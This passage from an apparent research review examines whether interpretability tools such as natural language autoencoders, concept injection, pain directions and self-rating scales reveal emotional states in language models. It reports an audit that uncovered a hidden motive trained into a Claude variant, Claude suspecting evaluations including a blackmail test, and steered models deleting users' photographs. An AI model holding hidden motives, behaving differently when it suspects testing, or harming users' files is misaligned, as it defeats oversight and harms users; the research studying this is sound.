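The verbalizer also works from a single hidden state. If a character's fear is stored at an earlier token and attention hasn't yet retrieved it, the verbalizer can only guess at the fear from a later token's hidden state. LatentQA decoders don't have this restriction because they receive the hidden states of many tokens at once.

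### Can a false description rebuild a hidden state?

The method assumes that a description good enough to rebuild a hidden state must also be accurate. But the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. With the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

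A plain-English description of a hidden state can be false. According to *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), reconstruction may capture only the gist of the state, without confirming any individual claim. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims against the text. About 64% of claims about themes held up, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about specific details.

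The researchers read descriptions for their themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. They also found that deleting a true claim from a description usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

This advice helps less with emotion. Anyone can check a theme such as "the passage is about grief" against the passage, but "the Assistant is grieving" is a claim about the model, and the figures above include no claims of that kind. Repetition is a good safeguard against random errors, but a verbalizer that infers grief from the topic will repeat that inference at every token where the topic is the same.

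In August 2026, Zhang and Turner tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. They trained one pair for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and warm-started another on statements Claude wrote that were related to each text but false. One was that arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model judged how many of each verbalizer's claims were plausible given the text.

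| Warm start | FVE before and after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The pair that started from false statements rebuilt the hidden states almost as well as the control, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. In the control, training improved the reconstruction but cut the share of plausible claims by almost two thirds. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, takes these results as evidence that training for reconstruction does not filter out false claims.

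This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and the last word matters a great deal for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner trained a pair using only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements can also carry information if they vary with the text. If the verbalizer always wrote "Portuguese fishing villages" for texts about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn to associate the phrase with those texts.

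These were small pairs, trained on a fifth as many documents as the version Anthropic released for the same model. Opus 4.6's verbalizer produces far more accurate claims, so the 7.6% figure doesn't apply to it. But its FVE is only about 0.61, lower than that of both Qwen pairs, so a higher FVE in one model than in another doesn't indicate more accurate descriptions.

The training did remove some errors. When every summary in the warm start ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. It was the same for every hidden state, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training would probably also stop a verbalizer from calling every text sad. But it might not stop one from writing "sad" whenever a text mentions death, because the word would help to identify the text even if the target represented the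 death without any sadness.

### How little one emotion word counts

Emotion may also be too small a part of a hidden state for the training to care much about it. The "blissful" scores in the preference experiment spanned a range of only 0.057, probably as a fraction of the hidden state's length. If so, a description that led the reconstructor to the wrong end of this range would add at most

$$0.057^2 \approx 0.003$$

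to the squared error. In the example with an FVE of 0.7, the total error was 0.15, so this would be about 2% of it. Mistakes about related emotions would add more, and an emotion word may help the reconstructor guess other things about the text. Still, the reward for getting the emotion right is probably small compared with the reward for getting the topic and the last word right.

Denamganaï measured how much a single false word costs, using the pair that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The method is to give the reconstructor a description $c$ and compare the result with the true hidden state:

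$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(AR(c),\, h)$$

Across 40 conversations, the verbalizer's description of a hidden state scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change one claim in each description, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and kept the altered descriptions that a separate check confirmed had a different meaning. The original scored higher than the altered description only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% interval, based on 35 conversations, is 47 to 73%.

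A false word increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true hidden state by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with 24 degrees for a description of a different conversation. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.8 degrees. The score therefore changed more when the wording changed than when a claim became false. If the same is true of emotion words, swapping "afraid" for "angry" would barely change how well the pair appears to work.

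The 60.2% is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's own description is true. In Zhang and Turner's control pair, which also described Qwen2.5-7B, more than 90% of claims were implausible. If the released pair is similar, many comparisons are between two false claims, and even a perfect judge would score near 50%. The study is also a single-author draft and covers only one pair of models. The reconstructor's output may contain more information than this score captures. A small classifier trained on that output distinguished original descriptions from slightly edited ones about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the cosine. Nobody has yet tried that classifier on the false descriptions.

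Picking out the right conversation is a much easier task, because a summary of the conversation is enough and needn't include anything about the model's own state. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that the method's descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates in 95.7% of cases, but linear probes classified the same hidden states better than the verbalizer did.

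### More than the text already shows?

If a verbalizer only describes the text, a researcher could read the text instead. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA decoder for Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly on average, and so did the same model when given the text and no hidden states. For Ministral 8B, the text-only version did better, with 68% against 61%. Pan and colleagues had used this kind of question to show that their decoder beat linear probes by 32 points, but the text-only results suggest that the questions didn't require access to the target model.

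Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from hidden states, then had a language model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This did about as well as the decoder on most of the questions. A decoder could therefore pass such tests by reconstructing the text, which is the concern raised about activation oracles, but the result doesn't show that decoders do this.

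For a stricter test, the researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people. When a person's details could be guessed from their name, the LatentQA decoder named the right country of origin 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when they shuffled the details between people. With invented names and invented details, the decoder scored 0% on all six questions, although the target models had learned the answers.

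They then reversed the roles, teaching the invented facts to the decoder and applying it to a target that had never seen them. The decoder's answers matched the invented facts 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the matches may be lucky guesses. But the target had no way of supplying these answers, so they must have come from the decoder.

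These experiments used small models and didn't include natural language autoencoders. As evidence for these autoencoders, Anthropic cites an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that had a hidden motive from its training. An automated investigator with a natural language autoencoder uncovered the motive in 12 to 15% of runs without access to the training data, compared with under 3% for investigators without an autoencoder. The texts used to train the autoencoder did not mention the motive, but the researchers had started the verbalizer as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also contained the knowledge. This matters a lot to someone who wants to know what one particular hidden state contains, though it makes little difference to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned.

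Emotion is a difficult case because the verbalizer shares the target's general knowledge of how people feel. When a user writes that her father has just died, the text, the target's internal state and the verbalizer's own expectations all point to grief, so a correct description is no evidence of which of them it came from.

### The missing test on emotion

A search found no published test of a verbalizer on emotion. The nearest case involves a behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call answer thrashing. The model kept giving 48 as the answer to a maths problem although its calculations came to 24, and it appeared increasingly frustrated. The researchers suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer in training and used the verbalizer's descriptions to investigate. They did not examine whether the descriptions also captured the frustration.

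Their work on whether Claude suspects that it is being tested comes closer to what is needed. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply and had a grader look for mentions of a test. The grader found them in more than 5% of the transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these, Claude never voiced suspicion. Steering Claude towards or away from the idea that it was being tested raised or lowered the rate as expected. But the researchers steered Claude while it wrote its replies, so the steering may also have changed the replies, and the verbalizer could have responded to those changes. The descriptions also omitted suspicion that Claude sometimes stated openly on the blackmail evaluation, even when they were taken at neighbouring tokens.

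For emotion, a first step would be to give the verbalizer an emotion vector instead of a hidden state and see whether it names the emotion. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a similar test with sparse autoencoder directions for Gemma 3 27B. They call it "super unscientific", but the descriptions were passable for some directions. When they did the reverse and used the reconstructor to turn a short label into a vector, the match was almost always poor. Failure to name the emotion would not prove much, because verbalizers train on whole hidden states and an emotion vector is a difference between averages. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to differences between hidden states, which is closer to what this test would need.

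A fuller test needs texts that suggest an emotion without naming it. *A Keyword-Free Clinical Stimulus Battery for Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion* (2026) provides such texts, each with a matched neutral version. A standard emotion classifier identified the right category for only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% for texts with obvious emotion words, so a verbalizer that did well on them could hardly be relying on keywords. It might still be inferring the emotion from the events described, since a good language model can presumably infer grief from a description of a funeral. To check for this, the researcher would also have to test the verbalizer's base model on the original text and on the text reconstructed from the hidden state, and confirm that the verbalizer does better than the base model in both cases. Comparing the verbalizer with emotion vectors applied to the same hidden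 states would show whether its sentences add anything to the vectors' scores.

The most informative part would keep the text fixed and change only the hidden state. While the target processes a finished transcript, the researcher would add a fear vector at one layer and have the verbalizer describe the hidden state at a later layer. Since the text is the same with and without the vector, someone reading only the text would have to guess whether it had been added. Denamganaï proposes this design for personas and notes that the altered hidden states may lie outside the range the verbalizer was trained on, which is a reason to keep the added vector small. As a control, the researcher would add random vectors of the same length. A grader who doesn't know which vector was added would check whether the description names fear or just something unpleasant. The researcher could also use the present-speaker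 and other-speaker vectors found in Claude to check whether the description attributes the fear to the right speaker.

A verbalizer that correctly reports an added vector might still rely on its own expectations in ordinary use. To test this, a researcher could train the target model to react unusually, for instance with delight at cancelled holidays, and start the verbalizer from the original model. She would first confirm with other methods that the target's internal reaction had changed. If the verbalizer's descriptions still mentioned disappointment, they would reflect how it expects people to feel.

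## Comparing the readout with what the model says about itself

Researchers have to train a verbalizer to describe hidden states, but the model under study can already answer questions. If a readout shows fear, researchers could ask the model whether it is afraid. Its answer would seem to either confirm the readout or count against it.

What a model says about itself doesn't reliably confirm or refute a readout. Suppose a user threatens to shut the model down. A readout that only detects threatening text will score high, and the model may say it is afraid because a character in that position would be. The two then agree only because both depend on the text. A denial can also be a product of training. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wanted to test how three Qwen chat models behave in a pain-like state, but the models almost always replied that, as an AI, they don't experience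 pain, so the researchers had to retrain them before starting the experiment. A model trained to give that answer may give it regardless of what its hidden states contain.

Training can also make a model more likely to claim feelings. Futurism's *Inflicting Pain* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's warning that a model claiming to be in pain may only be imitating the kind of response people find satisfying. A self-report is evidence about a state only if the state helped to cause the report.

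### What makes a report introspective

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its own state introspective. The first two are that the description is accurate and that it depends on the state it describes. A model that reports fear, for example, must have an active fear representation, and the report must depend on that representation. A model that learned in training to call itself a transformer is correct, but it would give the same answer without any access to its own workings.

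Third, the state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model steered towards fear might write three panicky sentences and then report fear based only on those sentences, which any other reader could also do.

The fourth condition is harder to test. If a researcher steers a model towards "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" simply because steering has made the word "love" more likely. Lindsey requires the model to have registered that it has the thought before reporting it. He tests this only indirectly, by asking the model whether it notices an injected thought. There is no obvious reason why steering towards "love" should make the model more likely to answer "yes".

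### Injecting a concept and asking about it

For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded Claude's hidden state just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector. He then told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while Claude processed the question and answered. A trial counted as a success if Claude answered coherently, said that it detected a thought, and only then named the right concept.

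Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose usual answer is "no", so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain its successes.

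Most injections did not produce a correct report, and some affected the answer without Claude acknowledging them. In one trial with the vector for "ocean" added, Claude replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made Claude write about the injected concept and ignore the question.

Random vectors also triggered a detection in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength. Claude then claimed to notice things like "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern. It may have detected a disturbance and made up the content.

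A model's report about its emotions can be partly introspective and partly invented. When Lindsey injected vectors related to being shut down or being appreciated, Claude named the concepts and also claimed to have an emotional reaction to them. The experiment can confirm that Claude named the right concept, but not that it had the reaction. Claude's reports were less reliable when the question was vague. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Claude said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, but only 2 of 50 replies to an injection seemed to reflect the injected concept.

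Post-training strongly influences these answers. None of the base models Lindsey tested detected injections more often than it raised false alarms, and some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms. Post-training could therefore change how readily a model reports emotions without changing its access to its own states.

### How a model detects an injected state

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce such reports. They showed three open models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and added a concept vector at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The researchers took the answer from the model's probabilities for its first output token, so the model had no earlier words of its own to infer anything from.

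Averaged over six sets of labels, the models picked the right token in 44 to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing uniformly among the positions. The researchers had chosen the 300 concepts that the models located best in earlier trials, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts. Accuracy also depended on the labels. With the digits shuffled, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection. When the researchers replaced the concepts with random vectors of the same length, accuracy on injected trials fell below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the models' success.

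Attention at each layer has several parallel heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Zou and colleagues found that one or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, help determine which position the model reports. When they redirected these heads' attention to a different candidate, the model usually reported that candidate instead. A group of 32 heads in earlier layers, the gate heads, affects whether the model reports any position. When the researchers replaced these heads' output with their output from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even when the router heads still supplied the location.

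So a model can contain information that would support a report and still answer that nothing happened. According to Zou and colleagues, Macar and colleagues had earlier found a similar mechanism, in which signs of an injection suppress components that otherwise produce a default "no".

Neither result shows that the model knows what it has detected. The task only requires the model to locate the vector, so it could locate an injection of fear without identifying it as fear. Zou and colleagues discuss an objection from Singh and colleagues, who argue that such results are consistent with a general ability to detect anomalies. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a change inside oneself is already a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. That may be right, but checking a fear readout against the model's own report also requires the model to tell fear from sadness.

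### A direction for pain

Pain makes a useful test case because Tagliabue and colleagues have extracted a direction for it from 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short sentences, each ending in "I feel:". Half describe physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, or repeated failure and confusion. The other half are controls, which describe fear, anger and disgust, bad news, painless sensations, or nothing emotional. They subtracted the average hidden state for the controls from the average for the pain sentences. They then removed the directions along which the controls' hidden states vary most, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with neutral text for Claude's emotion vectors.

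A randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher on the direction than a randomly chosen control 93 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Sentences about injuries that don't hurt score between the two, so the direction also responds somewhat to injury itself.

The pain direction's similarity to other unpleasant emotions depends on the baseline. Under the researchers' standard recipe, which subtracts sentences about those emotions from the pain direction, its average cosine similarity is 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. Sadness is still the nearest neighbour, at 0.38. Measuring all the directions from neutral text instead raises the figures for fear and negative emotion to 0.58 and 0.77. The same baseline effect made opposite emotions look alike in Jeong's small models.

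Tagliabue and colleagues argue that the direction represents harm to the model itself. They scored 420 conversations just before the model replied, in standard deviations from the model's average. Conversations in which the user insulted, gaslit or otherwise mistreated the model averaged +0.43. Neutral ones averaged −0.35, and ones in which the user was suffering averaged −0.60. Conversations in which the user was in physical pain scored lowest, at −1.43. When they changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the score fell in at least 22 of the 25 models, and the gap between it and the score for neutral conversations shrank by about half.

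Critics have offered two other explanations. Salvaggio (2026), in *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, suggests that the direction may mark the pain of whoever is about to speak. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that this test can't rule that out. The second explanation is that the direction only marks the topic of pain. It is based on a modified version of Qwen3.5-4B, whose developer claims that the directions for one's own and other people's pain are nearly the same and that insults to the model don't register.

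*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested the topic explanation on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Directions built from first-person and third-person sentences had cosines of 0.63 to 0.73, so they overlap a lot. But first-person pain scored about twice as high as third-person pain, relative to controls in the same grammatical person, a difference that a pure topic signal wouldn't produce.

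Ferrara then took 20 insults and threats and presented each as addressed to the assistant, to a coworker, or to the user by a partner. Insults to the assistant raised the score, but at the late layers where the directions came from, the same words raised it more when they targeted someone else. Harm to the assistant clearly scored highest in only 3 of 32 layers in Llama, 6 of 28 in the smaller Qwen model and 15 of 64 in the larger one. The results from this small set of sentences are evidence against both the topic explanation and the idea that the directions respond only to harm to the model.

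The direction may instead track the tone of the coming reply, as Claude's emotion vectors do at the same point in a conversation. Its positive end is associated with words such as "shame", "guilt" and "worthless", and its negative end with "calm" and "concern". A user with a kidney stone will probably get a concerned reply, while a user who keeps rejecting the model's work may get an apology. That would explain why other people's physical pain scores so low, which would be odd if the direction tracked the topic of pain. It would also explain why the score falls when users insult themselves, since the model is then likely to reassure them. Scoring the replies for guilt and concern would show how much of the difference their tone explains.

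### Asking a model about injected pain

Ferrara used this direction to test whether models can report a state that a readout detects. The main experiment covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Tagliabue and colleagues' adapter. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that removes the trained denial of feelings. Ferrara later repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with and without its adapter.

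Each model performed 120 neutral tasks while Ferrara added a vector for pain, sadness or fear at every token of the task and the answer. The vector's length was 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 or 1.5 times the typical length of a hidden state. In a new turn, Ferrara asked what had changed, without steering that turn's tokens. The model had to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, and nothing. Ferrara used three versions of the question, including one that simply asked how the model felt.

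A correct answer could have several uninteresting causes, and each comparison addresses one of them. In sham runs, Ferrara added no vector, which shows how often a model reports an emotion anyway. Random vectors show whether it reacts to any disturbance. A random vector of the same length might disturb the output less than the pain vector does, so Ferrara adjusted the lengths until both changed the probabilities of the next word by the same amount. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with steering, $P$, and without it, $Q$:

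$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

It is 0 if steering changes nothing and grows as the probabilities move apart. The random vectors matched the pain vector to within 3%.

The text-only condition tests whether the model merely infers its state from its own writing. Steering changes the model's answer to the task, and if the model has called itself stupid in that answer, it can infer from the text that something is wrong. Ferrara gave the model the same transcript, including the altered answer, but removed the vector from all the hidden states. A correct report is evidence that the model used the injected state itself only if the report disappears in this condition.

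There were hardly any. Three emotions, four strengths, three questions and three model versions make 108 conditions for the smaller models. In 106 of them, there was not a single task where the model named the emotion with the vector present and failed to name it from the text alone. With no such case in 120 tasks, the highest rate $p$ that is still compatible with the data at the 95% level satisfies

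$$(1-p)^{120} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.025$$

The study's bound of 2.5 percentage points comes from this. The other two conditions had one case each. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials with the pain vector, and without its adapter it reported all 17,640 times that nothing had changed.

At the highest strength and with one of the three questions, Llama reported a change in 8 more of 120 trials than it did from the text alone, but it didn't identify the change as pain. Ferrara compares this to Lederman and Mahowald's finding that open models detect an anomaly more readily than they identify its content.

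### Why the models did not report it

The state had not faded by the time Ferrara asked, which rules out the simplest explanation. A linear probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy when the vector was present in the earlier tokens, compared with 58 to 77% from the altered text alone.

Another possibility is that the question format doesn't let a model express what it detects. To check, Ferrara trained a small adapter to report the state correctly. The transcript contained the model's normal answer in every condition, so the adapter could not infer the state from the wording. After training on 80 tasks, the 7B and 8B models with the adapter were correct on all 40 held-out tasks, but without it they never named an emotion on the same transcripts.

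This shows that the information can reach the model's answer, but training may have created the path it takes. Ferrara also trained adapters on six directions and tested them on five others. Llama never named the new directions, and Qwen named them in 0 to 6% of trials. Qwen reported sadness as pain every time, presumably because pain was the most similar direction it had been trained on. The adapters seem to have learned to recognise particular vectors rather than to inspect emotions in general.

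The trained denial of feelings doesn't explain the silence either. With that denial removed, Qwen2.5-7B usually answered one of the three questions with "a pattern with no emotional character", but it did so in sham runs too.

A model may be able to report a state only while it is in that state. In a further experiment, Ferrara therefore kept the steering vector on throughout the question and the report. As a control, the same steered model judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage presented as someone else's. If steering makes the model attribute pain to everything, it will report pain both in itself and in the passage.

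| Without adapters | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its own pain, strength 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reports its own pain, strength 1.5 | 37.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Sees pain in the neutral passage, strength 1.5 | 38.3% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

Without the control, Llama's 37.8% would look like successful self-reporting. The same caution applies to *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, which describes a vector taken from models punished in a maze. Steering with this vector produces negative self-reports, but these could reflect a general shift towards negative language.

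The results for sadness and fear sometimes differed from those for pain. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the steered models named sadness or fear more often in themselves than in the neutral passage. The clearest case for fear was Qwen2.5-7B at the highest steering strength, which named fear in itself 37% of the time and in the passage 7.5% of the time. Some self-reports may therefore depend on the model's own state, although several of these differences were small.

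### Harmful choices without a report

The pain vector also affects what the models do. Tagliabue and colleagues gave steered models a choice between two labelled buttons. Some of the buttons deleted the user's files or photographs. In the first version of their paper, they claimed that models would harm users to relieve simulated pain, but they dropped this claim in a later revision, as Salvaggio points out.

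Ferrara's version of the task suggests why. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B chose a harmless button that promised relief over an inert one in 64% of trials. With the pain vector added, that fell to 34%. A model seeking relief should have chosen the relief button more often. Tagliabue and colleagues now think the vector mainly disrupts the model's avoidance of harm.

The disruption from steering is considerable. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B never deleted the photographs without steering. It deleted them in 80% of trials with the pain vector, 29% with a sadness vector and 23% with a random one. But when the alternative was a switch that did nothing, the pain and sadness vectors each led to deletion in 56% of trials, so the effect is specific to pain only for some choices. In the version with relief buttons, the steered model deleted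 the photographs in 92% of trials when the harmful button came first and in 16% when it came second.

Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in the reports it gave after making the relief-button choices with the pain vector added. The 7B model named pain less often when the vector was added back to the transcript than when it had the text alone. Ferrara concludes that a model can have a state that changes its behaviour and still give no sign of it when asked.

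A denial from such a model is therefore very weak evidence that the readout is wrong. A report that agrees with the readout also needs careful interpretation, since the model may have based it on the text. But the experiment doesn't show that the pain direction is a good readout of naturally occurring states. The probe learned to classify vectors that Ferrara had added, often large ones, and such vectors leave traces that are easy to detect. A state that arises while a model reads an insult may be weaker or take a different form.

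The label "pain" may also be wrong. When Ferrara checked the vector on Llama, it made completions self-critical, with words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but none mentioned physical pain. Shame wasn't among the possible answers, so a model that detected it would have had to pick another answer. This makes the models' failure to choose "pain" less surprising, but it can't explain why they so often answered that nothing had changed.

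Other models might report an injected vector even though Ferrara's did not. Ferrara tested three open models from two families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.1 identified injected concepts in about a fifth of Lindsey's trials, though Lindsey's test lacked a text-only condition and used ordinary words rather than pain. Lindsey also kept the vector on while Claude answered, whereas Ferrara's main experiment removed it before the report. Running both designs on the same model would show how much of the difference in results comes from the model.

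### Ratings on a numeric scale

A rating allows finer comparisons than a choice of labels, because a researcher can check whether it rises and falls with a readout. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran this check on eight open chat models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 100 ten-turn conversations for each. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity by telling the model to adopt opposite moods, such as happy and sad, and comparing its hidden states. After every turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was, and left the question out of the conversation that followed.

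Instead of taking the digit the model happened to produce, they averaged over its probabilities $P(d)$ for all ten digits:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d)}{\sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)}$$

If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its rating is 7.4. The rating therefore reflects small changes even when the most likely digit stays the same.

The ratings barely followed the probe scores from before the question. Over ten turns, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for those states fell. Wellbeing was the only state whose rating had a positive association with the earlier score in all eight models, and the association was weak. Even where a rating and an earlier score had a clear positive association, the score explained an average of 2% of the variation in the rating. For scores taken at the token where the model was about to give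 its rating, the corresponding average was 13.6%.

Asking the question also moved the probe score, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary next reply. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking displaces the state that the rating should measure. But a question about the length of the previous reply moved the score by just as much, so the shift has little to do with asking about feelings. Hidden states at the start of a reply partly reflect what the model is about to write, and a single digit is an unusual reply.

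The question can't change the hidden states of earlier tokens either, since each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. So the model could still retrieve the earlier state to answer. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the models do this.

The ratings have some connection to the hidden states. Steering along a probe's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. As a control, the researchers steered the two smallest Llama models with 20 random vectors. In these models, only four of the eight probe directions had a larger effect than every random vector.

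A useful rating should also be specific to the state in question. The rating was most strongly associated with the matching probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when picking one of the four probes at random would match in about eight. A finer comparison did show a slightly stronger association with the matching probe. The models' ratings of themselves were associated with their ratings of the user almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person. A high happiness rating may therefore reflect the conversation more than the model. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings were no more strongly associated with the state before the question.

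These results bear on how developers assess the welfare of their models. According to Martorell and Bianchi, two system cards (the reports that accompany new models) that Anthropic published in 2026 include welfare assessments in which the model rates its own sentiment on a numeric scale. One covers Claude Opus 4.7, and the other covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the second card, such ratings correlated at most moderately with emotion probe readings.

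Anthropic took those probe readings only after asking the question. In the small open models, ratings and probes agreed best at this point, partly because the hidden state there also contains the answer the model is about to give. If Claude behaves similarly, even a moderate correlation would overstate how well its ratings reflect its state before the question. Also reading the probes during the preceding reply would show how large the overstatement is. Asking Claude to rate the user's mood at the same point would show whether the rating is about Claude.

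## Writing an emotion in, and what it does to the next outputs

Writing an emotional state into a model can change its behavior even when nothing unusual appears in its self-reports, as happened with Ferrara's pain vector. The effect depends on which vector a researcher adds, where, and how strongly.

### Layer, tokens and strength

To write an emotion in, a researcher picks a vector $v$ of length 1, a layer $l$, a set of tokens $T$ and a strength $\alpha$. As the model runs, her program replaces the hidden state of every token in $T$ with

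$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \alpha\, n_l\, v$$

where $n_l$ is a typical length for hidden states at that layer. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same. A negative $\alpha$ subtracts the vector, which, unlike removing the direction, can push the score along $v$ well below zero. Subtracting "calm" may therefore produce agitation, where removing it would only leave the model without calm.

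Strengths from different papers are hard to compare. Sofroniew and colleagues use the average length of hidden states over a large dataset as $n_l$, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the length of the particular hidden state they are changing. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of judgement and choice in reasoning models, adds a vector of fixed length at every token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, multiply $v$ by eight times the root mean square of the hidden state's entries. That sounds enormous next to a strength of 0.05, but their main model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, has 3,072 numbers in each hidden state, so it comes to

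$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.14$$

of the hidden state's length. They do this at ten layers in a row, though. Each addition stays in the residual stream, so if the ten vectors point in similar directions, the total could be as long as the hidden state itself.

The number of steered tokens matters too. In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude "How does he feel?", began its reply with "He feels", and steered only the tokens up to that point, at a strength of 0.5. Each emotion vector made its own emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely. Claude had been told nothing about the man, so it made up a scene to fit the emotion. With the "desperate" vector, it wrote that he had called somebody 58 times. The text stayed fluent at this strength, but when the researchers steered throughout the evaluation in their blackmail experiments, they never went above 0.1.

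### How the vector reaches the next word

The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at layer $l$ is still part of the sum at the last layer, $L$. The final hidden state of a steered token changes by

$$\Delta h_i^{(L)} = \alpha\, n_l\, v + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\left(\Delta a_i^{(k)} + \Delta m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta m$ are the changes in what attention and the small per-token networks add at the later layers.

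The term $\alpha\, n_l\, v$ directly affects the next token through its dot product with each token's output vector. Claude's "calm" vector raises the scores of tokens such as "relax" and lowers the score of "desperate", while its "happy" vector raises the score of "excited" and lowers that of "anger".

The sum includes the indirect effects, which can be quite different from the direct ones. The later layers process the altered hidden state and may produce different results. With fear added, for example, they might represent an ambiguous email as a threat. This could make the model more likely to write "reply immediately", even if the fear vector doesn't directly raise the probability of those words.

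Attention can also carry the emotion from steered tokens to later tokens that were not steered and so lack the term $\alpha\, n_l\, v$. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, found where this kind of retrieval happens without steering. They had ten open models name the emotion in short descriptions of events, then copied parts of the last token's hidden state from one description's run into another's. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, copying the output of attention transferred the emotion only around layers 9 to 11. The last token also first attends to the emotionally important words at layer 9. Copying the whole hidden state from the early layers transferred nothing, presumably because the emotion had not reached the last token yet. This doesn't mean that adding a vector in an early layer would have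 no effect.

Finally, once a steered model has written a panicky sentence, that sentence is part of the text it has to continue, with or without the vector. Wang and colleagues relied on these last two routes when they added their vectors only at the last token of the user's message. The vectors could affect the first word of the reply directly, but the rest of the reply could take on the emotion only through attention or from the words already written. To separate the two routes, a researcher could remove the vector after the first sentence and compare the continuation with one from an unsteered model given the same sentence.

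### A worked example

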